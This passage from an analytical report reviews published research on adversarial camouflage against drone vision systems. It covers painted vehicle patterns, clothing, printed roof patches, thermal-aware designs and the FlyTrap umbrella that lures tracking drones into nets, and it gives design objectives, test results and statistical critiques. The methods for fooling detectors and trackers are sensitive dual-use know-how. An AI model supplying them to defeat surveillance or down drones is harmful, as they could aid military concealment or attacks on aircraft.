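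The effect was smaller on the model car. YOLOv3's precision fell from 0.91 to an average of 0.28, ranging from 0.18 in normal light to 0.36 in low light. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres for a full-size car. Lou and colleagues did not test the model car against other detectors, so their physical result applies only to the detector they used to design the pattern.

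In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing pattern to hide people from reconnaissance drones. They optimised it over many poses because clothing folds and stretches as the wearer moves. In digital tests, the pattern designed on Faster R-CNN hid the person from that detector 93.02% of the time. Without training on the person at several sizes, the rate fell to 58.96%.

These rates include people whom the detector would have missed anyway, and the paper gives no rate for ordinary clothes. SSD missed at least 24% of the people under every pattern, including patterns that hardly affected other detectors, so a large part of its miss rate may be unrelated to camouflage. The training also covered no camera angles steeper than 18 degrees, which is a narrow range for a drone. At that angle, a drone at a height of 100 metres is 308 metres from the person horizontally. In the outdoor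 trial, a drone filmed a person wearing a printed shirt and trousers. Yan and colleagues conclude that the pattern remained effective at varying distances, but they don't state how high the drone flew.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) produces a pattern closer to existing military camouflage. The designer fixes a palette and scatters 256 points, each with one of the colours. Every pixel takes the colour of its nearest point, which divides the fabric into angular patches. The optimiser can only move the points. The borders between patches are slightly soft, which provides a gradient for the optimisation.

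This work has the cleanest control of the four because it compares each design with random patterns in the same colours. With a night palette, the detector's average precision was 0.70 for people in the random pattern and 0.26 for people in the optimised one, so the arrangement of the patches must account for the difference. But when the researchers pasted the patterns as flat patches onto people in ordinary photographs, precision fell by only 0.02 to 0.06. They left printing and outdoor tests for later.

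### Why a pattern works on a detector it was not designed for

Two detectors that learn to recognise cars from similar photographs will probably both rely on features such as wheels, windows and outlines. Changes that make those features harder for one to detect are therefore likely to make them harder for the other.

The four-pixel truck detector from the start of the report shows that an attack can work when the substitute has some signs wrong, but fail when it has more wrong. The detector's weights are +2, −1, +3 and −2, the original image scores 1.9, and the detector reports a truck above 1.5. If the substitute has the wrong sign for pixel 2, the designer changes that pixel in the wrong direction, but the other three changes still bring the real score down to 1.3, and the detector no longer reports a truck. If the substitute also has the wrong sign for pixel 1, the score falls only to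 1.7 and the detector still reports a truck.

In the published tests, the "unseen" detectors are often close relatives of the one used for the design. For example, Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an added part that outlines each object. The Voronoi patterns were tested only on other versions of YOLO, all with weights from COCO, and the paper advises caution because every pattern was designed with one detector. The six conventional detectors in R-PGA's tests are more varied, and two of them use transformers, a different kind of network, but all six were trained on COCO. ACTIVE also worked against transformers, lowering their precision by between 37 and 69 points. The one that lost 69 was fragile even without ACTIVE, since a random pattern lowered its precision by 36 points.

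However, camouflage does not always transfer best between detectors that share a family name. VFACamou's pattern designed on YOLOv8 hid people from Mask R-CNN 78.72% of the time but from YOLOv9 only 13.64% of the time. The version designed on Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv8 in 66.10% of cases, almost as often as the pattern designed on YOLOv8 itself (66.86%). Model size may also matter, since Voronoi patterns lowered the average precision of a small YOLOv9 by 0.50 but that of a large YOLOv9 by only 0.18.

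R-PGA's hardest test was against two stronger detectors, DINO, whose precision fell from 0.90 to 0.74, and GLIP, whose precision fell from 0.94 to 0.67. Lou and colleagues describe this as "effectively compromising" such systems, but both still detected the painted car better than YOLOv3 detected the plain one. A drone that can run a detector this good would be much harder to fool with a pattern designed on YOLOv3.

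Camouflage can still transfer between models trained on different images. Suryanto and colleagues tested ACTIVE on two versions of a model that labels every pixel, one trained on COCO and the other on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The model's accuracy on car pixels fell from about 90% to 23% in the COCO version and 17% in the Cityscapes version. However, both collections show cars from near the ground, so they differ less from each other than from drone footage.

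None of these tests used a detector that a military developer had retrained on battlefield images. If the developer started from public COCO weights, some shared features may survive retraining, and a pattern designed on the public version could still work. It could be less effective if the retrained detector has new classes. ACTIVE lowers the scores of every class in the detector it uses, but has no direct way to lower the score for "howitzer" if that detector lacks the class. Zhang's *PhyCamo* reports that a similar method, tested on tanks as well as cars and pedestrians, reduced a model's average precision by 55%.

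Resolution is a bigger unknown, because R-PGA simulated distances of up to 20 metres, while the Hornet flies at 300 to 500 metres. Through the same lens, a vehicle appears a twentieth as wide at 400 metres as at 20 metres, and fine details of the pattern blur together.

*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu et al., 2024) used simulated overhead images at a more realistic scale. Each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres, about twice as fine as in the earlier example of a Hornet's camera. The paper's unrestricted pattern hid 95.77% of the vehicles that the detectors found in normal paint, after subtracting any it newly revealed. When the researchers redrew the scenes in Blender, a more realistic renderer, the figure fell to 70.02%. A pattern covering the whole vehicle can therefore work at low resolution, at least in simulation.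 But the researchers tested it on the same three detectors they had used to design it. Those detectors had been trained on synthetic images and performed poorly on real ones, with average precision between 49% and 64%.

A different sensor could defeat the pattern altogether. A thermal camera detects heat, so printed colours may not affect it. Even an ordinary camera may record the colours differently at dusk or through haze. Replacing a Voronoi pattern's palette removed nearly all of its effect, even with the same shapes, and changing the brightness of a single colour could raise the detector's average precision by 0.17.

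### When people also look at the images

Many of the patterns computed to defeat detectors are bright mosaics or resemble graffiti, which people would easily notice on a truck in a field. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, argue that camouflage should also convince human observers, because they often take part in the decision. Ukraine's defence ministry says an operator approves each strike.

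Making a pattern less conspicuous usually makes it less effective. ACTIVE's most effective version was smooth but free to use any colours, and it reduced YOLOv3's precision to 20.21%. Making its colours closer to the background's raised this to 28.22%, and Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern still looked abstract. This loss of effectiveness is modest compared with the gap between ACTIVE and the naive camouflage.

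Practical limits reduced the camouflage's effectiveness more. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues restricted one design to blocks about 15 centimetres wide in five colours taken from the background, and left the windows clear so the driver could see out. In Blender, this pattern hid 44.64% of vehicles, compared with 70.02% for the unrestricted pattern and 20.24% for random blocks in background colours. A unit with stickers and limited time could perhaps produce the restricted version, but the unrestricted one needs a specialist printer and trained installers.

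Fang and colleagues train an image generator to edit photographs of vehicles so that each vehicle keeps its shape, matches its surroundings and lowers a detector's confidence. One version copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings, so a real vehicle would need repainting each time it moved to a new place. The other copies features common to the whole scene. They report that average precision fell by more than 38%, with some transfer to other detectors and to physical objects.

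Claims that a pattern looks natural need checking against how the researchers measured it. Yan and colleagues showed that their clothing matched the background colours better (75.32% similarity, compared with 64.22%), but they report no test with human observers. However, the Voronoi paper describes a 2025 study by Van der Burg and colleagues in which networks such as YOLO were a reasonable stand-in for people when judging camouflage, except at close range. This similarity between networks and people may explain why the naive pattern did so well against the detectors in Suryanto's test.

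How much weight to give human observers depends on when they see the images. Suppose the software detects a truck with a vivid pattern 20% of the time and a person notices it 90% of the time, while the figures for a more natural pattern are 50% and 40%. If a person watches all the video alongside the software, and the two make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one of them finds the truck is

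vivid: 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 92%; natural: 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%.

If the person sees only what the software has already flagged, both have to notice the truck:

vivid: 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%; natural: 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

The natural pattern is much safer when a person views every image, but the vivid one is slightly safer when software filters the images. On a drone with no link to an operator, like the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia, only the software's detection rate of 20% or 50% matters during the attack. The truck's owner would still have to worry about reconnaissance drones, because people do watch their video.

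## Printed patches photographed from the air

Covering a whole vehicle in a pattern takes specialist printing or a lot of paint, whereas a crew could fix a printed sheet to the roof in minutes. The sheet only has to work from above. But it is small, and printing changes its colours and the camera loses some of its detail before the image reaches the drone's model. Woo and Lee examined this loss in 2026, using patches on and around a car.

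### A small patch on a large aircraft

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues proposed hiding military aircraft with a patch. They knew of no earlier attack designed to hide objects in aerial images. An aircraft is hard to cover with a net, and its outline may still show under one. The researchers expected armies to let software search drone footage and pass only its detections to an analyst, so the patch had to fool only the software.

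They digitally pasted patches onto aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images and ran a YOLOv2 detector on them. The table gives the detector's average precision.

| Patch | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, a fifth as wide and high as its box | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| On the aircraft, a tenth as wide and high | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Beside the aircraft, a fifth as wide and high | 99.0% | 83.3% |

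The small patch covers only 1% of the bounding box, so its effect comes almost entirely from the pattern. The large patch hid aircraft better, but noise of the same size had about half the effect. Making the small patch less colourful weakened it considerably. Adhikari and colleagues did not print any patches, although they expected printed ones to behave similarly.

### What the designer minimises

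Woo and Lee's method follows one that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used to hide people behind a patch about 40 centimetres square. The designer starts with random pixels, pastes the patch onto cars in training images and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce

*L* = max(*S*) + 0.01 × NPS + 2.5 × TV.

max(*S*) is the highest objectness score that the detector gives any box in the image. If this score is below the threshold, the detector reports nothing. Thys and colleagues compared lowering this score with lowering the score for the class "person". At a threshold of 0.4, the detector found 26% of the people it had found without a patch when the patch lowered objectness, 78% when it lowered the class score, and 87% when it was random noise. One patch designed to lower both scores came to look like a teddy bear, another of the detector's classes.

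The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. It adds up the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. Total variation (TV) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for a noisy pattern and low for a smooth one.

Suppose one patch lowers the highest objectness score to 0.15, with a colour penalty of 10 and a smoothness penalty of 0.16. Its total is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.65. A second patch lowers the score only to 0.20, but its penalties are 6 and 0.10, so its total is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.51. The second patch scores better under this method because, although it fools the detector slightly less, more of its effect should survive printing.

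Woo and Lee tried seven weights for the smoothness penalty on a patch around the car. With no penalty, the patch reduced objectness by 33%. A weight of 1 raised this to 81%, while a weight of 40 gave an almost uniform colour and a reduction of 47%. The test was digital, so easier printing can't explain the improvement from 33% to 81%, although Woo and Lee describe the results as a balance between printability and strength. More likely, the patch takes up so few pixels in the image that fine noise averages out.

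### Two measures of success

In the digital tests, Woo and Lee measured the attack's strength by the average objectness reduction rate. For each car, they divided the fall in its objectness score by its original score, then averaged the results. A higher rate means a stronger attack. A car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, has a reduction of 67%.

This requires two images that are identical except for the patch, which a photographer can't take outdoors. The measure used for photographs was the objectness score ratio, which is the average score in frames with the patch divided by the average score in frames without it. If the average falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the ratio is 0.33. A lower ratio means a stronger attack.

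### On the roof or around the car

The detector was a YOLOv3 model retrained on overhead pictures of cars, and the attacker had full knowledge of it. The roof patch measured 1,189 by 841 millimetres, the size of an A0 poster. The patch around the car was three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. Woo and Lee also tried strips on only two sides. Without a patch, the detector's mean average precision was 56.22%.

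| Digital test | Objectness reduction, computed | Objectness reduction, random | Precision, computed | Precision, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98% | 20.01% |
| Three strips | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46% | 27.28% |
| Two strips | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85% | 39.65% |

The three strips reduced objectness most. In real photographs, the roof patch did better.

| Car and conditions | Camera | Ratio, roof patch | Ratio, three strips |
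|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, sun | Building, 40 m | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| White, sun | Building, 40 m | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Grey, shade | Building, 40 m | 0.255 | – |
| White, shade | Building, 40 m | 0.197 | – |
| Grey, moving | Building, 40 m | 0.343 | – |
| White, moving | Building, 40 m | 0.286 | – |
| Grey, sun | Drone, 60 m | 0.509 | – |
| White, sun | Drone, 60 m | 0.746 | – |
| Blue, shade | Drone, 60 m | 0.208 | – |

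Woo and Lee suggest that strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so a small error in placement or a change of viewpoint disrupts the effect. A roof patch stays fixed to the car. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the reversal comes from two stationary cars in sunlight. There was also no reversal in the detector's mean average precision, which was already slightly lower with the roof patch than with the strips in the digital test.

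The two measures can disagree because a large average reduction in objectness need not hide many cars. Suppose two cars each have an objectness score of 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5. A patch that lowers both scores to 0.45 reduces objectness by 50% and hides both cars. A patch that lowers one score to 0.05 and the other to 0.60 reduces objectness by 64% on average but hides only one car. Average precision also counts false detections, which a patch can add.

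Woo and Lee's photographs and physical results come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, a 2021 study by Andrew Du and colleagues, which they credit. The ratios are identical, and the 2021 study had already reported the reversal. Du and colleagues took the street photographs from a tenth-floor balcony, and these gave Woo and Lee's headline range for the roof patch, 0.197 to 0.343. The drone footage gave a much wider range, 0.208 to 0.746. In that footage, the patch had the most effect on the blue car, which the detector identified with lower confidence even without the patch.

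Even so, these patches worked better than RAND's similarly sized ones, which had no apparent effect on detections of the Jeep. One likely reason is that Du and colleagues designed each patch at roughly the size it would appear in the image. They also trained each patch on hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height as the later tests. An army hiding a truck seldom knows the drone's camera and height this precisely.

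Du and colleagues did not photograph cars with random patterns on their roofs, so nobody can tell how much of the printed patches' effect came from covering the roof. Random patterns reduced objectness by 51% in their digital car-park test. The printed patch on the white car reduced it by only 25% in the drone footage, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

Most of a patch's effect on truck detection can come from covering part of the truck. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2023), Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas pasted patches onto vehicles in drone images. A random patch lowered a small YOLOv5 model's precision on trucks from 0.46 to 0.14, and a patch computed to fool the model lowered it to 0.03. Precision on cars fell from 0.87 to 0.70 with a random patch and to 0.27 with a computed one.

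Digital rankings also failed to predict physical ones in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024). A patch coloured to match grass did worse than an earlier design in digital tests but better when printed two centimetres square, placed on the roof of a model car and photographed to simulate a drone's view from 30–60 metres. It reduced the detector's precision to 27.4%, compared with 30.8% for the earlier design.

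### Simulated weather

Woo and Lee trained some patches on images with artificial snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and brightness changes. They conclude that this didn't help and may have hurt, because it lowered the objectness reduction for all three placements, whether or not the test images had weather effects. For example, the roof patch's reduction on ordinary images fell from 72.59% to 53.76%.

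Their average precision figures show the opposite. In all six comparisons, the detector did worse against the patches trained with weather. On ordinary images, for example, its average precision with the two strips was 5.54% after weather training and 10.85% without it. The fair conclusion is that simulated weather did not reliably help, since the result depends on the measure.

Woo and Lee suspect that fog, rain and bright light each favour a different design, so the optimiser produces a bland compromise. No one has checked this with printed patches in real rain or fog. Du and colleagues printed only the patches trained without weather effects, because those had done better in their digital tests.

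### When a lower score hides a vehicle

A lower objectness score protects a vehicle only if it falls below the detector's threshold. Du and colleagues show a car whose score fell from 0.914 to 0.288 with strips around it, and two cars whose scores fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396 with patches on their roofs. The detector misses all three cars at a threshold of 0.5 but finds the two with roof patches at 0.3.

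If a plain car scores 0.9, the white car's ratio of 0.746 in the drone footage implies an average score of 0.67, which is above a detection threshold of 0.5. The grey car's ratio of 0.509 implies an average of 0.46, slightly below the threshold, so it would probably still be detected in many frames.

An average over many frames, like one over many camera directions, can hide moments when the car is easy to detect. Du and colleagues therefore also plotted how often the detector found each car at different thresholds, and the rates differed considerably among the three cars.

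The drone's developer can lower the threshold too, though this produces more false detections. Shrestha and colleagues' 2026 study of roof decals illustrates successful attacks on a detector in which vehicles' scores often fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to only between 0.42 and 0.49. A threshold of 0.4 would have been low enough to detect those vehicles, but not the jet fighters in one of Adhikari and colleagues' digital examples, whose scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.14.

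### How many pixels a patch covers

For a camera that points straight down, the width of a patch in pixels is

*n* = *W* × *s* / (2*h* × tan(*θ*/2)),

where *W* is the width of the image in pixels, *s* the width of the patch, *h* the camera's height and *θ* its horizontal field of view. The denominator is the width of ground in the picture.

Shrestha and colleagues simulated a camera similar to that of a DJI Phantom 4, with an 84-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. For a patch one metre across, the formula gives

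20 metres: 1,280 × 1 / (2 × 20 × 0.900) ≈ 35.5 pixels,

60 metres: 1,280 × 1 / (2 × 60 × 0.900) ≈ 11.8 pixels.

Tripling the camera's height cuts the patch's width in the image to a third and its area to a ninth, from about 1,260 pixels to 140.

The finest details disappear first. A camera needs at least two pixels to show one dark stripe and one light stripe. From 20 metres up, each pixel covers 2.8 centimetres of ground, so black and white stripes 5 centimetres wide are nearly two pixels each and remain visible. From 60 metres, each pixel covers 8.4 centimetres, so most pixels mix black with white and the stripes blur towards grey. Blocks of colour 20 or 30 centimetres wide remain visible at both heights, though their edges soften.

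Shrinking the frame before analysis removes more detail, and motion blur, haze and video compression can too. A longer lens restores detail in the patch, but it also shows the detector more detail in the truck.

Designers can allow for this loss of detail. Shrestha and colleagues designed a patch two metres wide with 256 pixels on each side, while one camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. Each camera pixel therefore averaged roughly 50 design pixels. The researchers blurred the pattern during the computation so that it could not depend on details the camera would lose. Even so, the patch's success against a model that labels individual pixels fell steeply with height, as described earlier.

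### From 50 to 90 metres

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EVD4UAV*, tested how height affects digital patches added to real drone images. They photographed vehicles in California and Ohio from directly above at 50, 70 and 90 metres, and labelled 90,886 of them in 6,284 images. They then pasted a patch onto each vehicle's roof, 50 pixels wide at 50 metres, 40 at 70 metres and 30 at 90 metres.

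The table gives average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three detectors attacked with patches designed on them. DETR is a transformer-based detector. Without patches, all three scored above 0.91 at every height.

| Detector | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| DETR | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

All three patches were weakest at 90 metres, although the patch sizes Sun and colleagues chose slightly favoured the attacker there. A real patch 50 pixels wide at 50 metres would be about 36 pixels wide at 70 metres and 28 at 90. Covering the roof with a plain patch hardly affected YOLOv8, whose precision stayed at 0.97 or higher, so the pattern itself caused the drop.

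Patch size in pixels only partly explains the results. With a 30-pixel patch designed on YOLOv8, that detector's precision was 0.84 at 50 metres, 0.40 at 70 and 0.75 at 90. A 30-pixel patch covers more of the roof as the car gets smaller in the image, which helps the attacker. But the patch worked less well at 90 metres than at 70, possibly because Sun and colleagues had shrunk a 50-pixel design to make the smaller patches.

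The patches also transferred less well to other detectors from greater heights. At 50 metres, the patch designed on YOLOv8 lowered Faster R-CNN's precision to 0.51 and DETR's to 0.31, fooling DETR better than DETR's own patch did. At 90 metres, their precision was 0.92 and 0.86, not far below their results without patches. Sun and colleagues also designed two patches using general-purpose image models instead of an object detector. One had no more effect than random noise, and the other was clearly better than noise only at 70 metres. An army that knows nothing about a drone's detector would gain little from such patches.

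All these patches were digital, so the results include the loss of pixels but not the effects of printing, light or a curved roof.

### Designing with measured ink

The usual printability penalty relies on a generic list of colours. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the results with the colours they had requested. Mean chroma, a measure of colourfulness, fell by 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

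They then computed one patch using only colours the printer had produced and another using evenly spaced digital colours, with all other settings the same. They repeated each computation three times and tested the patches in simulation. The printable patch was clearly more effective against three of six models that label individual pixels with fixed classes, but less effective against two of four object detectors. A palette with more vivid versions of the same hues worked about as well, so the printable patch's successes were not due to its dull colours.

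The choice of hues mattered more. Three palettes with the same number of colours, and similar brightness and colourfulness, had success rates between 3.5% and 13.6% against one model. Shrestha and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their comparison shows how limiting a design to colours the printer can reproduce affects its success rate, but not what happens when the printer replaces colours outside that range.

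The two patches made object detectors lose between 2.9% and 6.8% of vehicles, but an ordinary decal of the same size caused losses of 1.1% to 4.9%. The computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points.

The task is difficult partly because one printed patch has to work on many vehicles and from many positions. Shrestha and colleagues showed this with a model that labels individual pixels. When they designed a separate patch for each image, without limiting its colours, it removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. A single patch designed for all the images removed 6.5%. A picture of a vanished vehicle may therefore be weak evidence of how well a patch would work when printed and used.

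### What 21 failures can rule out

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. They scaled the camera distance to match a drone's height. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle without the decal every time, and the decal never hid it. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of 21 failures would be (1 − *p*)²¹. Setting this to 5% gives

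*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3%,

so success rates above 13.3% are unlikely. The simulated rate was 12.1%, which is just below this limit. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time by chance. The photographs therefore don't show that the decal works less well in print than in simulation.

The 13.3% upper limit is also uncertain because it assumes that the 21 pairs are independent, when they came from only seven combinations of vehicle and camera position. If each combination counts as one trial, the limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues recognise this clustering in their analysis of confidence scores, but not in the 13.3% figure.

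The decal hid a vehicle once, when the detector's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356, but they excluded that photograph because it corresponded to a height below the simulated range. They estimate that a proper test would need about 100 pairs, and a full-size vehicle outdoors would be more convincing than a model on a driveway.

### Printed colours in a thermal image

Printed colours can also affect a thermal camera, because dark surfaces absorb more sunlight than pale ones. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) photographed coloured foam boards with ordinary and thermal cameras and trained a small network to predict how warm each colour would look. This let them design one pattern to fool a detector in both kinds of image. They printed it on boards 1.2 metres square, put the boards on car roofs and filmed them with DJI drones. They report that the pattern worked at different distances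 and angles.

Their formula for surface temperature balances absorbed sunlight against radiated heat but leaves out cooling by the air. In sunlight of 800 watts per square metre and air at 20°C, it predicts about 106°C for a black surface and 46°C for a white one, assuming both radiate heat at 95% of the theoretical maximum. Even light wind would reduce that contrast. Long and colleagues state that solar radiation is always present, whatever the weather, but it is absent at night, when drone crews depend most on thermal cameras.

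## FlyTrap: a pattern that draws a tracking drone closer

A pattern can also make a drone fly dangerously without hiding anything from it. In February 2026, Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, presented FlyTrap, a printed umbrella for someone a camera drone is following. When the person opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, the tracker's box shrinks to a small part of the pattern. The drone then flies close enough for someone to catch it in a net or knock it down.

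### How the box sets the distance

The user starts tracking by drawing a box around a person on the controller's screen. The drone then holds its distance by keeping the box at its original size, so it flies forward when the box shrinks.

For a simple camera, the height of the box in pixels is *fS*/*d*, where *S* is the person's real height, *d* the distance and *f* the camera's focal length in pixels. At the intended distance *d*₀, the height is *fS*/*d*₀, and the drone holds it there. If a pattern makes the tracker report a box only *s* times its true height, the drone stops advancing when

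*s* × *fS*/*d* = *fS*/*d*₀, which gives *d* = *s* × *d*₀.

Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels and a person 1.7 metres tall stands 10 metres from the drone, so the true box is 170 pixels high. With *s* = 0.4, the tracker reports 68 pixels, and the drone advances until the reported height is 170 again. The true height is then 425 pixels, and the drone is 4 metres away.

The false box lies on the umbrella, so *s* depends on how much of the umbrella it covers. A box 40 centimetres high gives *s* = 0.4/1.7 ≈ 0.24, and a drone set to follow at 10 metres settles at about 2.4 metres, where the boxed part of the umbrella looks as tall as the whole person did at 10 metres.

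Xie and colleagues prove a similar relation, but they define their shrink rate as a ratio of areas and then use it in the proof as a ratio of lengths. They conclude that a shrink rate of 0.5 halves the distance. But a box with half the area is 0.71 times as high, so a distance of 10 metres would shrink to 7.1 metres, not 5.

### Why the box has to keep shrinking

The drone advances only while *s* is smaller than *d*/*d*₀. If the intended distance is 10 metres, *s* must be below 0.8 to pull the drone past 8 metres, below 0.4 to pull it past 4 metres, and below 0.05 to pull it past half a metre. If a pattern's *s* is constant, the drone therefore comes only part of the way and stops.

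As the drone approaches, the umbrella also fills more of the picture, and the camera picks up details it could not resolve from farther away. If these details break the tracker's lock, the approach ends, because the drone's software acts on a box only when the tracker's confidence is high enough.

One pattern that Xie and colleagues computed looked like a standing person. The tracker locked on to this figure at every distance, so *s* hardly changed. To pull the drone closer, they simulated its approach while designing the pattern, by enlarging each training image in steps and drawing the umbrella as it would look at each distance, a method they call progressive distance-pulling. The resulting pattern resembles a cascade, and the tracker's box covers a smaller part of it as finer detail becomes visible. Phone videos of the printed umbrellas at 2 to 8 metres confirmed the difference between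 the two kinds of pattern.

The person holding the umbrella can keep turning it towards the drone, which isn't possible with a pattern painted on a truck. In simulation, the pattern tolerated aiming errors of about 10 degrees but became much less effective at 30 degrees.

Xie and colleagues first tested the patterns digitally on four trackers: MixFormer, which uses a transformer, and three versions of an older design called SiamRPN. They counted a frame as a success if the tracker's box lay entirely on the umbrella, was small enough and had high enough confidence, then averaged the success rate over many thresholds. The progressive patterns scored 53.6%, a plain photograph of the tracked person pasted onto the umbrella scored 36.0%, and the ordinary computed patterns scored 33.9%.

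The photograph did much worse with a new person in a new place, scoring 12.6%, while the progressive patterns scored 34.0%. The computed pattern's advantage is therefore that its owner does not have to print a new umbrella for each person and place.

### Trials with the researchers' own drone

Xie and colleagues report a 100% success rate against a drone they built themselves, whose tracker they knew completely. For safety, and to measure distances more easily, an experimenter carried the drone forward instead of flying it, stopping when the tracker's box was as large as it had been at the start.

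The researchers tested each umbrella from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, with the same person and location as in the training videos. They counted how often the drone came within three distances: 9 metres, where a net gun can reach it; 6 metres, where an attacker can project false images into its camera; and 0.5 metres, where the holder can hit it with the umbrella.

| Pattern | Trials | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
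|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, four trackers | 28 | 28 | 27 | 0 |
| Progressive, two trackers | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The 9-metre result is weaker than it looks, because a drone that starts 6 to 9 metres away is already in range of the net gun. The half-metre result is much harder to achieve. From 12 metres, *s* must fall to about 0.04, and only the progressive patterns achieved this, as expected from the geometry. But each progressive umbrella had only seven trials, and an umbrella with a true success rate of 65% would still succeed in all seven about 5% of the time.

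Carrying the drone also removes the effects of momentum, wind and any delay between the tracker and the motors. A flying drone might overshoot and hit the umbrella, or lose the pattern as it tilts to accelerate.

### Flights with three commercial drones

The researchers tested three drones whose trackers they did not know: the Mini 4 Pro and the Neo from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, and the HoverAir X1. Xie told Military.com that they chose leading consumer models with large market shares, according to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026). Each drone made ten flights. The Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres from the person, while the other two follow at about 2 metres by default.

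| Drone | Start | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

The Mini 4 Pro therefore stayed out of net range in four flights and never came close enough to hit. These rates are rough because each drone had only ten flights. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

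The best evidence that the pattern worked as intended is a recording of the Mini 4 Pro's controller screen, which shows DJI's tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flew forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. In separate demonstrations, the researchers caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella.

The researchers also repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any umbrella covering the person would have drawn the drones in. However, they report no flights with a photograph of a person printed on the umbrella. The only pattern that worked on the commercial drones resembled a standing person, so a photograph might have worked too.

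Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the tracking checks that DJI builds into more advanced models. The HoverAir X1 also has no obstacle-avoidance sensors, as DroneXL points out, so it had nothing to check its camera against. But the starting distances explain part of the difference. A drone that starts at 2 metres reaches half a metre when *s* is 0.25, while the Mini 4 Pro, which starts at 12 metres, needs an *s* of about 0.04 to get that close.

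They do not explain all of it, because with *s* at 0.25 the Mini 4 Pro should have settled at 3 metres, but it came within 6 metres in only three flights. Either its software stopped the approach or lost track of the pattern, or the lighter drones crashed partly because they overshot.

UC Irvine (2026) states that FlyTrap can work in varied weather and lighting. The paper doesn't break down the commercial flights by weather or light, so the success rates apply only to conditions on the test days. Crouching behind the umbrella seemed to help, but Xie and colleagues did not measure by how much.

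### Knowledge of the tracker

Xie and colleagues designed every pattern using a tracker whose parameters they had. They argue that a real attacker could get the same knowledge by buying the same drone and reverse-engineering it, and they cite earlier work on DJI drones and on recovering neural networks from compiled programs. They did not reverse-engineer any of the three commercial drone models.

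The argument is reasonable for a drone that anyone can buy, but the cited drone study is not a very close precedent. DroneXL describes that 2023 study as decoding the signals that DJI drones use to broadcast their pilots' locations. Extracting a usable tracker from a device can be much harder, as attempts to extract models from phones showed.

An attacker who doesn't know a drone's tracker must rely on a pattern designed on another one. In the digital tests, progressive patterns, which pull a drone closest when its tracker is known, scored 4.0% on average against trackers they weren't designed on, compared with 13.1% for ordinary patterns. The ordinary MixFormer pattern did best, at 18.2%, and its umbrella was the one that worked on all three commercial drones. The patterns designed on SiamRPN failed on all three.

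Xie and colleagues offer two explanations for the MixFormer pattern's success. Many trackers may respond to a human shape, and attacks designed on transformers may transfer better. Because only one umbrella succeeded, they cannot tell the two explanations apart.

An attacker who owns the same model of drone can also learn a lot without opening it. The controller displays the tracker's box, so the attacker can try several umbrellas in a field and see which ones shrink the box. An army facing an unfamiliar military drone can't see that display. But a drone caught in a net is likely to be in better condition than one recovered from a crash, and Xie and colleagues mention reverse engineering as one reason to capture a drone. A pattern that transfers only some of the time could therefore help the army capture a drone and obtain the tracker it needs to design a better pattern.

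### Checks between frames

A drone's software can check for signs that its tracker is wrong. Many attacks on detectors make bounding boxes flicker, jump or take an odd shape, so several defences check whether the results are consistent from one frame to the next, or with a second model. Xie and colleagues tested FlyTrap against three of these defences, then redesigned the patterns to pass the checks. The first two tests used recorded videos with the umbrella pattern added digitally.

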